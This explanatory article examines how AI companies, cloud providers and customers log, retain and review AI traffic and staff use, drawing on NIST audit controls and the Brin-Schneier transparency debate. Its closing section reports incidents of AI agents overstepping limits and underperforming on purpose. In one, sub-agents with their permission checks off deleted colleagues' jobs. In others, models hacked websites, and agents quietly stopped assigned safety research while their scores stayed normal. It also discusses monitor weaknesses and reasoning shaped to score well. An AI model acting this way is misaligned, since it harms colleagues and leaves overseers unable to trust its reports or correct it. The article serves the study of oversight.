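# Who is exempt from logging in AI oversight

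## Who is recorded, who keeps the record and who may read it

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems do and what people do with them. Most of it depends on logs, which are automatic records of what a system or a person did and when. An audit log is one that an organisation keeps so that somebody else can later check conduct, including who read or changed other records. Companies and regulators use these records to find out whether a customer used a model to write malicious software, or which employee opened that customer's conversations.

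Logs cover some parties far more fully than others. A party may be exempt because of a law, a contract or a software setting that nobody changed, or because it holds the only copy of the log.

### The records behind one request

Suppose a bank employee asks the bank's AI assistant to summarise a loan agreement. The assistant runs on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The bank uses the model through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers.

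The bank can keep a full transcript only if somebody there has switched on invocation logging, which is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once on, it copies each prompt and response into storage in the bank's own AWS account, along with the time, the model and the identity that made the call. AWS fills in that identity automatically, so the caller cannot make one up. But if the assistant makes every call under one role and one session name, the log will show the assistant and not the employee. Calls through `bedrock-mantle`, one of Bedrock's entry points, leave no entry in this log. Because the storage belongs to the bank, the bank's administrators control who may read or delete the transcript. A separate AWS record called CloudTrail shows that a call took place and who made it, but not the text, according to Barking Iguana's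 *Flash Cards · Governance*, a set of study notes.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps its own copy of all prompts and outputs of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on them. AWS staff may read traffic flagged by a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. AWS's *Data retention* words the permission more broadly, allowing AWS to review any request to these models. If the bank has set its account to allow no retention, Bedrock refuses the request. AWS would normally keep no copy for review if the bank sent the same question to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8.

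Anthropic imposed the retention condition but receives no text on this route. In June 2026 it began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied the rule on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. When a bank buys access directly from Anthropic, Anthropic keeps the copy and deletes it automatically after the retention period, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it longer. Anthropic also promised to log all human access to this data, according to an announcement quoted by a commenter in the forum thread by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

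If the bank had given its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version of OpenAI's chatbot, it would have seen more. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns employees that an administrator may be able to open, export, keep or delete their prompts, files and outputs. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, found that until May 2026 the written terms had let only end users view their own conversations. Only a workspace owner can grant permission to pull message text through the compliance interface, and ordinary administrators do not have it by default. Chats that an employee locks with a PIN still appear in that interface's logs.

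According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, employers cannot use the interface to delete what OpenAI logs internally for audit or security. The compliance logs are append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones stay unchanged, and OpenAI keeps them for 30 days. OpenAI also logs every authenticated request to read them. In December 2025 it added logs of administrators' actions to the same platform. OpenAI's terms, as captured by ConductAtlas in July 2026, allow authorised employees to access stored business data from its programming interface if they need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. The terms also allow access by specialised outside contractors.

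### Logging, retention, monitoring and human review

People who argue about whether an AI company "logs" its customers often use the word for four different things. Logging is making the record. Retention is how long someone keeps it before deleting it. In monitoring, software or people examine activity or logs for signs of misuse or malfunction. Human review is the part of monitoring in which a person reads the content. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security rules from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists making audit records (control AU-12) separately from retaining them (AU-11).

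A party can be exempt from any one of these and subject to the rest. The bank's calls through `bedrock-mantle` do not appear in the bank's own log, but AWS may hold a copy of the text. Under zero data retention, an AI company does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, but software may still examine them while processing the request. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material even for customers with this arrangement, and keeps any suspect image for a person to check.

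Some customers' content is also logged but exempt from human review. Under one OpenAI option, the company stores a customer's content in encrypted logs and lets no person read it unless the law requires it. AWS publishes a ready-made policy for customers who accept retention but forbid human review, though these customers lose access to models whose developers require such review.

A company can monitor text without holding it. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer controls the encrypted storage, software checks for misuse, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. A company can also keep a record without monitoring it, for example by storing every prompt for years and never looking at one.

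These options weaken abuse detection. In 2025, Microsoft cautioned Azure OpenAI customers that its detection of abuse may be less accurate without human review. OpenAI also shifts responsibility for users' conduct to the customers whose content it excludes from its abuse logs. A company that promises no employee will read a prompt may still keep a copy, and software may still examine prompts that the company promises not to keep.

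### The parties

Seven parties recur in disputes over AI records. The user types the prompt. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools, often over many steps. A business customer buys access to a model for its staff or its own products. The operator is the organisation that runs an AI system and controls its settings. This is often the AI company, but it can be a cloud provider or a customer. The table lists the operator's staff and leaders separately because leaders can give orders to the people who keep the logs. A government client is a public body, such as a ministry, army or police force, that uses a system supplied by a company. A regulator enforces the law on the others. The table shows the usual pattern, but contracts and settings create many exceptions.

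| Party | What others usually record about it | What it can usually read |
|---|---|---|
| User | Prompts, outputs, sign-ins, device details | Own conversations |
| AI agent | Calls to the model, under the account it runs on | Whatever that account can open |
| Business customer | Its staff's traffic, unless it has an exemption | Staff conversations and its own logs |
| Operator's staff | Access to customer data, where the operator logs it | Customer data, for support or abuse investigations |
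| Operator's leaders | Depends on the operator's own rules | Potentially whatever the staff can read |
| Government client | Depends on contract and secrecy law | Its own logs, sometimes as the only holder |
| Regulator | Official files, which open-records laws may expose | What others hand over by law or on request |

Users are recorded more than any other party but have the least access to the records. This is asymmetric visibility, in which one party can see another's conduct but not the reverse.

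### The standard rules for audit logs

Computer security specialists had to deal with the people who run the logs long before large AI models existed. Privileged users are a particular problem because their accounts can change systems, permissions or logs that ordinary accounts cannot. Several controls in the NIST catalogue, which US federal agencies use, specifically address these users.

Under control AC-5, separation of duties, an organisation should split sensitive work among different people. The people who control access to a system should not also administer its audit functions, so that anyone who wants to misuse the system and hide the traces needs an accomplice.

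The full text of NIST control AC-6(9) is "Log the execution of privileged functions." According to NIST, these functions include creating accounts and disabling or altering security controls. Choosing which events the system records is also a security function, so when an administrator switches off a log, the system should record that action.

AU-9 requires the organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named people when it detects any of these. Audit information includes the log's settings as well as its contents. AU-9(4) allows only a subset of privileged users to manage the logging. NIST's reason is that people with privileged access who are themselves the subject of an audit may inhibit the audit or modify its records. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* places this control in the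 moderate and high baselines, the sets of rules for systems where a failure would do more serious harm. The baseline for low-impact systems does not include it.

An administrator who can edit the log can break a rule and then delete the entry that recorded it, which an ordinary user cannot do. The administrator may also be able to delete the trace of the deletion. Nobody granted this exemption from logging; it comes with the administrator's account. It also makes the rest of the log less trustworthy, because a reader can no longer tell a quiet month from an edited one, and the administrator could have written the entries against other people.

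Somebody has to run the logs, so the power to change them cannot be removed altogether. NIST's AU-12(3) provides for authorised people to widen or narrow logging within minutes or hours when a threat appears. NIST's other remedies make misuse harder. An organisation can store the log on a different machine from the one it describes, write it to media that accept data only once, give some privileged users read-only access, or require two people to approve any deletion. Cryptographic signatures also help to reveal later changes to the log.

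NIST leaves blanks in most of these controls for the organisation to fill in, so the organisation decides who belongs to the "subset of privileged users". Separation of duties assumes two people who are free to refuse each other, but a chief executive who can dismiss both the administrator and the auditor can instruct both. NIST suggests rotating the second approver to make collusion less likely, but a new approver would answer to the same executive.

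### Reasons for leaving someone out

Privacy is the reason customers give most readily for exemption from logging. Prompts can contain medical histories, legal advice or the personal data of people who never consented, and Microsoft accepted in 2025 that some customers may have no right to let it store and read such material. NIST is also cautious about recording staff. It advises using session audits (control AU-14), which can capture keystrokes and websites visited, only in well-defined situations, such as suspicion of a specific individual, and after consulting lawyers and privacy officials. Privacy is a strong argument against keeping and reading content, but a much weaker one against logging which employee opened a customer's file, because that log protects the customer's privacy.

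State secrecy limits who may read a log. Under NIST's rules on information flow, a system may not pass Top Secret material to a destination labelled Secret. A log that contains a classified prompt is itself classified, so a company's ordinary reviewers cannot read it. NIST also notes that US privacy law may exempt law-enforcement records from disclosure to the people they describe. These limits don't justify keeping no log, because a ministry can record everything and give the record to an inspector with the right clearance.

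Logs can expose the trade secrets of both customers and AI companies. One commenter in lebovic's thread pointed out that "all traffic" from a coding agent amounts to a firm's entire codebase. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* addresses this for large customers by dividing the work. One customer said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." AI companies' most important secrets are their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) and the methods behind them. Detailed records of work on either would be useful to a rival.

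One reason for gaps in logging is the resources it takes. NIST allows organisations to limit logging to save system resources, and notes that recording whole sessions can slow a system down. Storage also costs money, and OpenAI's compliance customers who want more than 30 days of logs have to download and store them. But limited resources explain short retention better than they explain who gets left out, because a log of which staff members opened customer data is tiny compared with the prompts of all the customers.

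The log can also become a target for theft. It brings together information that used to be scattered across many firms' documents and conversations, so a thief who gets in once gets all of it. Shorter retention, encryption under the customer's own keys and fewer readers all reduce the risk. Deleting everything removes the risk, but also makes it impossible to work out later what happened.

### Brin's case for watching the watchers

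The best-known argument against one-way records comes from the American science-fiction writer David Brin. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he defended what he called "reciprocal transparency", the principle that ordinary people must be able to see the powerful if the powerful can see them.

*The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of Brin's book, describes two cities of the near future. Both have cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and in the room where officers watch the rest. An officer in the second city follows the rules carefully when she arrests a teenage shoplifter, because she knows that strangers are watching.

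Brin predicts that cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says, and that the rich and powerful will have them in any case, so a ban would deprive only everyone else of them. He also argues that criticism is the only cure people have found for error, and that because leaders hate to hear it, others have to be able to see what leaders do. He therefore thinks the question worth fighting over is who controls the cameras. He does not think openness will always work, and a later chapter of the book deals with conditions under which transparency fails to deliver accountability and secrecy may be the only hope for the "little guy".

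At the bank, reciprocity would mean that employees could see whether an administrator had opened their conversations. OpenAI logs requests to its compliance interface for security and compliance purposes, but reciprocity would also require showing those entries to the employee. A full version, symmetric transparency, would subject people who monitor others to rules comparable to those for the people they monitor.

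In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) argued that equal disclosure benefits the powerful more. He gave the example of a police officer who demands identification. The officer can use it to search databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list, while seeing the officer's badge gives the citizen no comparable power. Schneier likened existing power to an exponent that sets how much new information is worth to its holder. To use invented numbers, if information *x* is worth *x* to a citizen and *x*³ to the police, and both sides learn twice as much, its value doubles for the citizen but rises eightfold for the police, which widens the gap between them. In a summary quoted by Brin (2013), another security specialist, Dan Geer, likewise says that preserving a balance of power means little if the effect of new information is non-linear.

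Schneier wanted forced openness for government because it narrows the difference in power between government and laypeople. He opposed it for laypeople because it would widen that difference. As evidence, he cited the case of Erik Crespo, whom New York police arrested at seventeen over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

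In his reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin accepted that power multiplies the value of information but argued that secrecy makes this worse, because the elite can then exploit their advantage unseen. He argued that weak individuals can pool their influence in campaigning organisations, and that rival elites can be set against one another, as regulators are against companies. He also warned against subjecting only the elite to scrutiny, because someone has to decide who counts as elite, and elites will probably write the definition and exploit every exception in it.

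Brin and Schneier agree that the police should be on camera but disagree about whether everyone else must be too. On exemptions from AI logs, Schneier has the better principle: the more power a party holds over others, the stronger its reason for staying off the record needs to be. Brin's warning is about practice, and NIST's controls support it because they contain blanks that the organisation under audit fills in. Crespo's recording helped him because a court was ready to act on it. An employee who learns from an access log that a manager has been reading her conversations also needs to be able to report it to someone who can act.

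## Business customers whose prompts AI companies do not keep

Businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models can ask OpenAI not to log their prompts, an option that people who use ChatGPT at home don't have. Anthropic offered businesses a similar exemption but refused it for its most capable models in June 2026. Within three months, it offered the exemption again to some of the customers who had objected.

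### OpenAI's default and its exemptions

OpenAI logs what businesses send through its API (application programming interface, which lets one company's software call another's) to look for abuse. These abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as a classifier's verdict on a prompt. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

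A customer who wants an exemption has to ask OpenAI's sales team, accept extra requirements and wait for approval. An approved customer can choose between Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR), for the whole organisation or for a single project. Both keep the customer's text out of the abuse logs. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI can still store text for the customer's convenience, such as a response that a program will fetch later. ZDR turns this storage off for the main ways of calling a model, even if the customer's program is set to use it.

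Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover every feature. If an approved customer uploads files for later use or saves conversations on OpenAI's servers, the content may stay there until the customer deletes it. Encrypted intermediate calculations from recent prompts can also stay on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the exception for suspected child-abuse images applies to both exemptions because US law requires OpenAI to report such material. Under a power called Safety Retention, OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's exemption for a particular model if it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep text that its classifiers flag and let people read it, but it still does not keep the rest of the customer's traffic. OpenAI promises to tell the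 customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to a customer that has done nothing wrong, such as a hospital, but it also gives a customer that has done something wrong the chance to stop or change supplier before OpenAI starts keeping its text.

### Consumers, whose chats stay on file

Zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reported that users can stop OpenAI from training models on their chats, but that the company still checks them with automated tools and human reviewers. OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and covert influence operations. In September 2026, news reports described contractors reading ChatGPT conversations.

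If a patient types their medical history into ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps a transcript that a reviewer could open later, but it keeps none if a hospital sends the same history under zero data retention (ZDR).

A court can also override a company's promise to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and sought chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API traffic under zero data retention (ZDR). Until its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, OpenAI had to keep conversations that users on the covered plans deleted, while businesses with ZDR could still send prompts that it did not keep.

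### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners can use. Anthropic already kept consumers' chats, so nothing changed for them. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use the new models, but could stay exempt by using only older ones. Anthropic has applied the rule to each version since, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

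One threat Anthropic gave as a reason is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Software that examines each request alone and then discards it cannot count the attempts. Anthropic also cited state espionage and data extortion.

There is some evidence of this problem. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described attackers who used a customer's stolen account or key against that customer's own systems, staff or clients. Anthropic had seen such attacks and caught several only by looking at multiple requests together, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog ai.rud.is.

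However, the rule does not cover Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes case studies of attackers from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving these model families. This is partly because Fable 5 became available only in June. Still, an attacker with access to a ZDR account can use an older model and leave no transcript with Anthropic.

Anthropic paired the rule with limits on its own staff. By default, nobody at the company can read the retained text. When automated systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access creates an entry in a log that Anthropic says reviewers "cannot suppress or modify". This follows NIST's principle that people being audited should not control the audit's records. But Anthropic's promise covers only reviewers, and somebody else at the company presumably administers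 the log. Eligible organisations can also add "access transparency audit logs". In cloud computing, that phrase usually means a log that shows customers when the supplier's staff opened their data, which is close to what Brin meant by reciprocity.

On Google Cloud, as on Bedrock, the retained text stays with the cloud provider. A customer who wants to know who has opened its prompts there needs a record of access by the provider's staff, because Anthropic's log covers only its own reviewers.

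### OpenAI's answer and Anthropic's partial retreat

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because of Anthropic's retention rule. On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative for them, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI said the system would allow it to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). Without naming Anthropic, it added that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their supplier keep sensitive content. Axios compared the two companies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

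On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets the customer hold the retained text in its own cloud account. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic limits this ZDR arrangement to customers' own internal business applications, decides who is eligible and can withdraw it. CX Today's headline was overstated, because 30-day retention remained the default for everyone else.

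The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, in the same announcement, that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time". Anthropic let selected customers use the models for months with no stored data. It may have judged that a large bank is unlikely to misuse Fable, but it also gave stolen keys as a reason for retaining data, and a bank's key can be stolen. Classifiers still check requests as they arrive, but they can't protect traffic that bypasses them, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported an eleven-month gap in that coverage.

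OpenAI began a phased release of Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by Convective, a consultancy that advises businesses on AI. OpenAI's developer documentation now describes the system as a configuration that customers can set up.

The status of EFS is less clear. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes it as "rolling out to eligible customers in phases" and warns that filling in the form does not guarantee access. But Anthropic's page on covered models, which it updated for the November release, still describes the rollout as yet to come and extends the temporary ZDR offer to Fable 5.2. At least some customers were therefore still using Anthropic's strongest public model without retention or the system meant to replace it.

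### A stolen key

An invented example shows why both companies want to look across requests. An insurer's software sends an AI model 2,000 requests each working day, or about 44,000 a month, all from the same two servers. Nearly all are for claim summaries, and about 40 a month are for computer code. A thief finds the insurer's API key, a password-like string that identifies its account, in a file an engineer published by mistake.

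That night the thief sends 60 requests, including one for an explanation of how a common remote-access program stores login sessions, one for a script that lists the files on a shared drive, and one for a polite email telling staff to reinstall some software. Systems administrators ask for such things every day, so a classifier that judges each request separately passes them all. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used a similar example, in which questions that each look like ordinary research together suggest a cyberattack.

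The night's requests look very odd compared with the previous month's. In a few hours, the key was used to request code more often than in that whole month. The requests came from an unfamiliar address, outside working hours, and several mention the insurer's own servers. Because 60 requests add only 3% to a normal day's total, volume alone would not have exposed the thief.

Some of this comparison is possible without the text. The time, address and number of requests are metadata, which OpenAI treats separately from prompts and responses when it contains no customer content. But a careful thief could work during office hours from a computer inside the insurer, and then the main difference would be in the content of the requests. The insurer could make the comparison itself if it kept its own transcripts.

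A 30-day window is also weak against a thief who sends only a few requests a day, because after a month the software compares new requests with a "normal" record that includes the thief's own traffic.

### How the designs work

The table compares Anthropic's ordinary 30-day retention with EFS and the two forms of Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the text in one form, and OpenAI stores it in the other, called Private Retention.

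| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | EFS | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud storage | OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing it, unless the customer adds its own | The customer | The customer can hold a key that decryption requires | The customer, according to OpenAI's preview |
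| What the software examines | Retained traffic | A rolling window of traffic | Each request, then patterns across related ones | The same |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic, on its own platform | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The same |
| Whether the AI company's staff can read the text | Approved reviewers, through a controlled path | Not under fully automated review | Only if the customer shares it | Only if the law requires it |

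EFS has three options, each of which a customer must choose: storage in its own account, its own encryption keys, and fully automated review. The table describes a customer that has chosen all three. Anthropic's software then searches the stored traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials, and sends any flags straight to the customer. The insurer's security team would see the odd requests and could ask its engineers whether anyone had sent them, which an Anthropic reviewer could not find out as easily.

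Private Safety Processing starts with a check on each request. Convective, summarising OpenAI's implementation guide, describes what happens next:

- If a classifier refers an exchange for closer examination, or a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
- The system writes the encrypted record into the customer's own storage, with an expiry date 30 days later. The customer must not set its storage to delete these records sooner.
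- OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to each record, but no copy of the text. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key cannot open the record by itself.

Whether the thief's 60 requests with the stolen key are recorded depends on the sampling rule, because nothing in them would cause the classifier to refer them. If the rule picked one exchange in a hundred at random, it would miss all 60 about 55% of the time. The real sampling rate may be much higher, and OpenAI may combine the sample with metadata. Keeping every exchange for a month would avoid this problem but create a much larger store of sensitive text.

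In August OpenAI said that Private Retention customers would control the keys to text on its servers and that its staff would have no copy. Yet Private Retention still has its exception for legally required human review. If only the customer can decrypt the text, OpenAI would need the customer's help to produce a readable copy for a court. If OpenAI can decrypt it without the customer, the text is as exposed to an order like Judge Wang's as any other record the company holds.

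For a customer with Private Safety Processing, "zero data retention" now includes storing up to 30 days of encrypted prompts in an account that the customer has to protect. Both companies still call their offer private, which is true in one sense. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information.

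### Whether retention breaks regulated firms' own duties

More than 100 customers objected to Anthropic's rule, saying that their own obligations prevented them from accepting it. A bank that lets a new supplier hold client data may have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. Rules on privileged legal material, unpublished financial information and drug-safety reports limit who may read such material, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those allowed. Some firms also cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

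The argument about who can read the prompts is the strongest. A classifier flagging a document about hacking doesn't entitle a law firm to waive its client's privilege, and encryption doesn't help if a reviewer can still open the text. The argument about suppliers is stronger for a bank that buys directly from Anthropic than for one that uses Bedrock, where AWS already holds the bank's data. But a bank that uses Bedrock still has to consider who at AWS may read a flagged prompt.

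The GDPR claim is weaker in the broad form CX Today reported, that storing the data violates the law. The GDPR allows a company to store personal data if it has a legal basis, keeps the data no longer than its purpose requires and protects it properly. Keeping data for thirty days for security could meet those conditions. A hospital's own contracts or national health law might still forbid it.

None of these duties forbids keeping a record. The banks already monitor their own staff. They objected to a record that Anthropic held and could read, and they accepted EFS because it puts the transcripts under their control.

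The firms also had unusual influence over the outcome. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. It also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight members helped to decide what automated review may see and when a person may look. Government clients can also get reduced monitoring through Microsoft's Azure Government cloud. A small clinic has the same duty of confidentiality as a hospital chain, but it has to fill in the form and wait for Anthropic to decide whether it is eligible. By Schneier's standard this is backwards, because the most powerful parties have found it easiest to stay off the supplier's record.

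### When customers review their own alerts

The customer's own staff now have to read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* told security managers that the queue was "now yours to staff". A global bank has night staff who can cancel a stolen key within minutes, but a smaller company may not open the alert until Monday. Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers that store their own data must pay their cloud provider for storage and for each time the software reads or writes it.

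Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR shifts the burden of investigation to the customer, and that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record. Suppose the thief in the insurer example sent one harmful request and 59 others that the system never sampled. The insurer could read the harmful request but would need its own transcripts to reconstruct the other 59.

Customers can also destroy evidence, by accident or on purpose, because they administer the storage. OpenAI's index could show that a record is missing, but only if somebody compares the index with the storage. Even then, OpenAI cannot tell what the record contained.

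Attacks that involve several customers are even harder to detect. If a group steals keys from ten firms and sends a tenth of its requests through each, each firm sees only a small oddity rather than the whole plan. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it could notice ten similar ones in the same week, but it would then have to ask the firms for the text. In EFS, Anthropic's software may be able to link the cases, but the company's announcement describes flags that go to customers and does not mention a central team that receives them.

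The worst case is a customer that is itself the wrongdoer. Alerting the customer makes sense when its keys are stolen, because it wants to stop the thief. But if the head of the customer's security team is misusing the model, EFS sends the warning to the suspect. Anthropic could reduce this risk by requiring each customer to name a second recipient outside the team that uses the model, such as its internal auditor. That would not help if the customer is a small company whose owner is using Claude to plan an attack. OpenAI's more limited signal is better in that situation, because it lets OpenAI suspend the account. But OpenAI would be acting on a category and a severity score, and an innocent customer could clear itself only by handing over the prompts it had paid to keep private.

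## Staff and contractors inside AI companies

Anthropic promises to log every time one of its reviewers opens a customer's text. It keeps separate records of how its own staff and contractors use the models, and in August 2026 it disclosed two gaps in them. One employee had used the models without any logging, and for eleven months the company had kept no record of the warnings its filters should have raised about some 50,000 contractors.

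Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. It needs records at least as good as those of customers' use, because staff can have stronger models and more access. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable model at the time of its disclosure was one it called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Claude also writes a large majority of Anthropic's production code, so employees now do much of their work through an agent.

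### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, meaning the work its staff give to coding agents. The monitor is an AI model that reads trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work. It looks for misalignment, or behaviour that goes against what the agent's developers or users intend. OpenAI mostly uses its most capable models as monitors, but it also runs older ones over the same trajectories because a model might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself.

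The monitor reads a trajectory after the agent has acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a faster version could eventually check actions before agents take them.

In five months the system covered tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan. About 1,000 trajectories, or roughly 46 a week, reached the moderate level and went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security investigation teams. Even if the total was only 20 million, that is about one trajectory in 20,000. Many of the 1,000 came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the system. Most of the misconduct OpenAI sees involves an agent so focused on finishing its task, or appearing to, that it ignores other instructions.

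OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels. This is a useful check, but employees can only report what they notice, so it doesn't measure how many interactions both they and the monitor missed.

If the unmonitored share is 0.1% for trajectories as well as for traffic, 20 million monitored trajectories imply about 20,000 unmonitored ones. If these were scattered at random across thousands of staff, nobody would be exempt for long, but if they were concentrated in one team, that team would be entirely exempt. The 99.9% figure also covers only coding, and an employee can use a model to analyse confidential data or plan an experiment without writing code.

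OpenAI assigns severity levels based on the agent's conduct. If an employee orders an agent to do something improper and it obeys, the agent has done what its user intended, so a misalignment monitor may not flag it. The trajectory would still show who gave the order.

### How Anthropic monitors its own use

Anthropic was already automatically monitoring its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, when it published its first risk report in February 2026. An appendix to the second, *Risk Report* (2026), dated 14 August, describes two kinds of safeguard. Offline monitoring examines agents' work afterwards, and blocking measures prevent actions, for example by confining the agent to a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems.

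In the offline monitoring, Claude models read internal traffic and flag suspicious cases. They read some kinds of agent use in full and sample others, some very lightly. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers, according to ai.rud.is. OpenAI's figure is almost the same, and software does nearly all the reading at both companies.

In February and March, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. It did not specify the others in the public report, to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's assessment of how serious those weaknesses are.

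Reviewers may fail to act on the warnings they receive. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. As a result, models trained on those tasks for longer than they should have.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he pointed out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old transcripts. His criticism of the monitoring is fair, but the case also shows the value of keeping logs, because Anthropic could search the saved transcripts for something nobody had been looking for at the time.

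### The employee whose use was not logged

In the first of the August disclosures, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, so there were no transcripts to search, and its offline monitoring didn't cover it either. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started several sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them then deleted a large number of jobs (programs running or waiting to run on the cluster).

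Anthropic learned of the incident from the missing jobs. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

Several explanations fit the evidence equally well, because each would leave the same jobs missing. The sub-agent may have mistaken other people's jobs for its own, as Anthropic thinks. It may have read its open-ended task as permission to clear the cluster. Or it may have known that the jobs belonged to colleagues and deleted them to free up computing power for itself. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Clearer job labels might prevent the first problem, and narrower instructions might prevent the second. The third would be a fault in the model, which Anthropic would need to look for in every other copy. A log of the sub-agent's commands might have settled the question, for example by showing whether it looked up who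 owned the jobs before deleting them.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, describes another incident, in which Anthropic had set a group of Claude agents to search for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. This was legitimate safety research, but one agent was uneasy about it and decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. It wrote this decision in a notebook that the agents shared, and other agents followed its example while their automatic scores stayed normal. After three days somebody noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook. Monitoring had failed here too, but Anthropic could use the record to reconstruct what the agents had done and the reasons they had given.

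Those reasons are evidence of the agent's motive, but they don't prove it. During some training runs, Anthropic had accidentally exposed models' private reasoning to its scoring system, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. The rate of this exposure reached 5.1% in the affected training of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. A log of the deleting agent's reasoning might therefore have misrepresented its motive, a weakness that the log of its commands would not have had.

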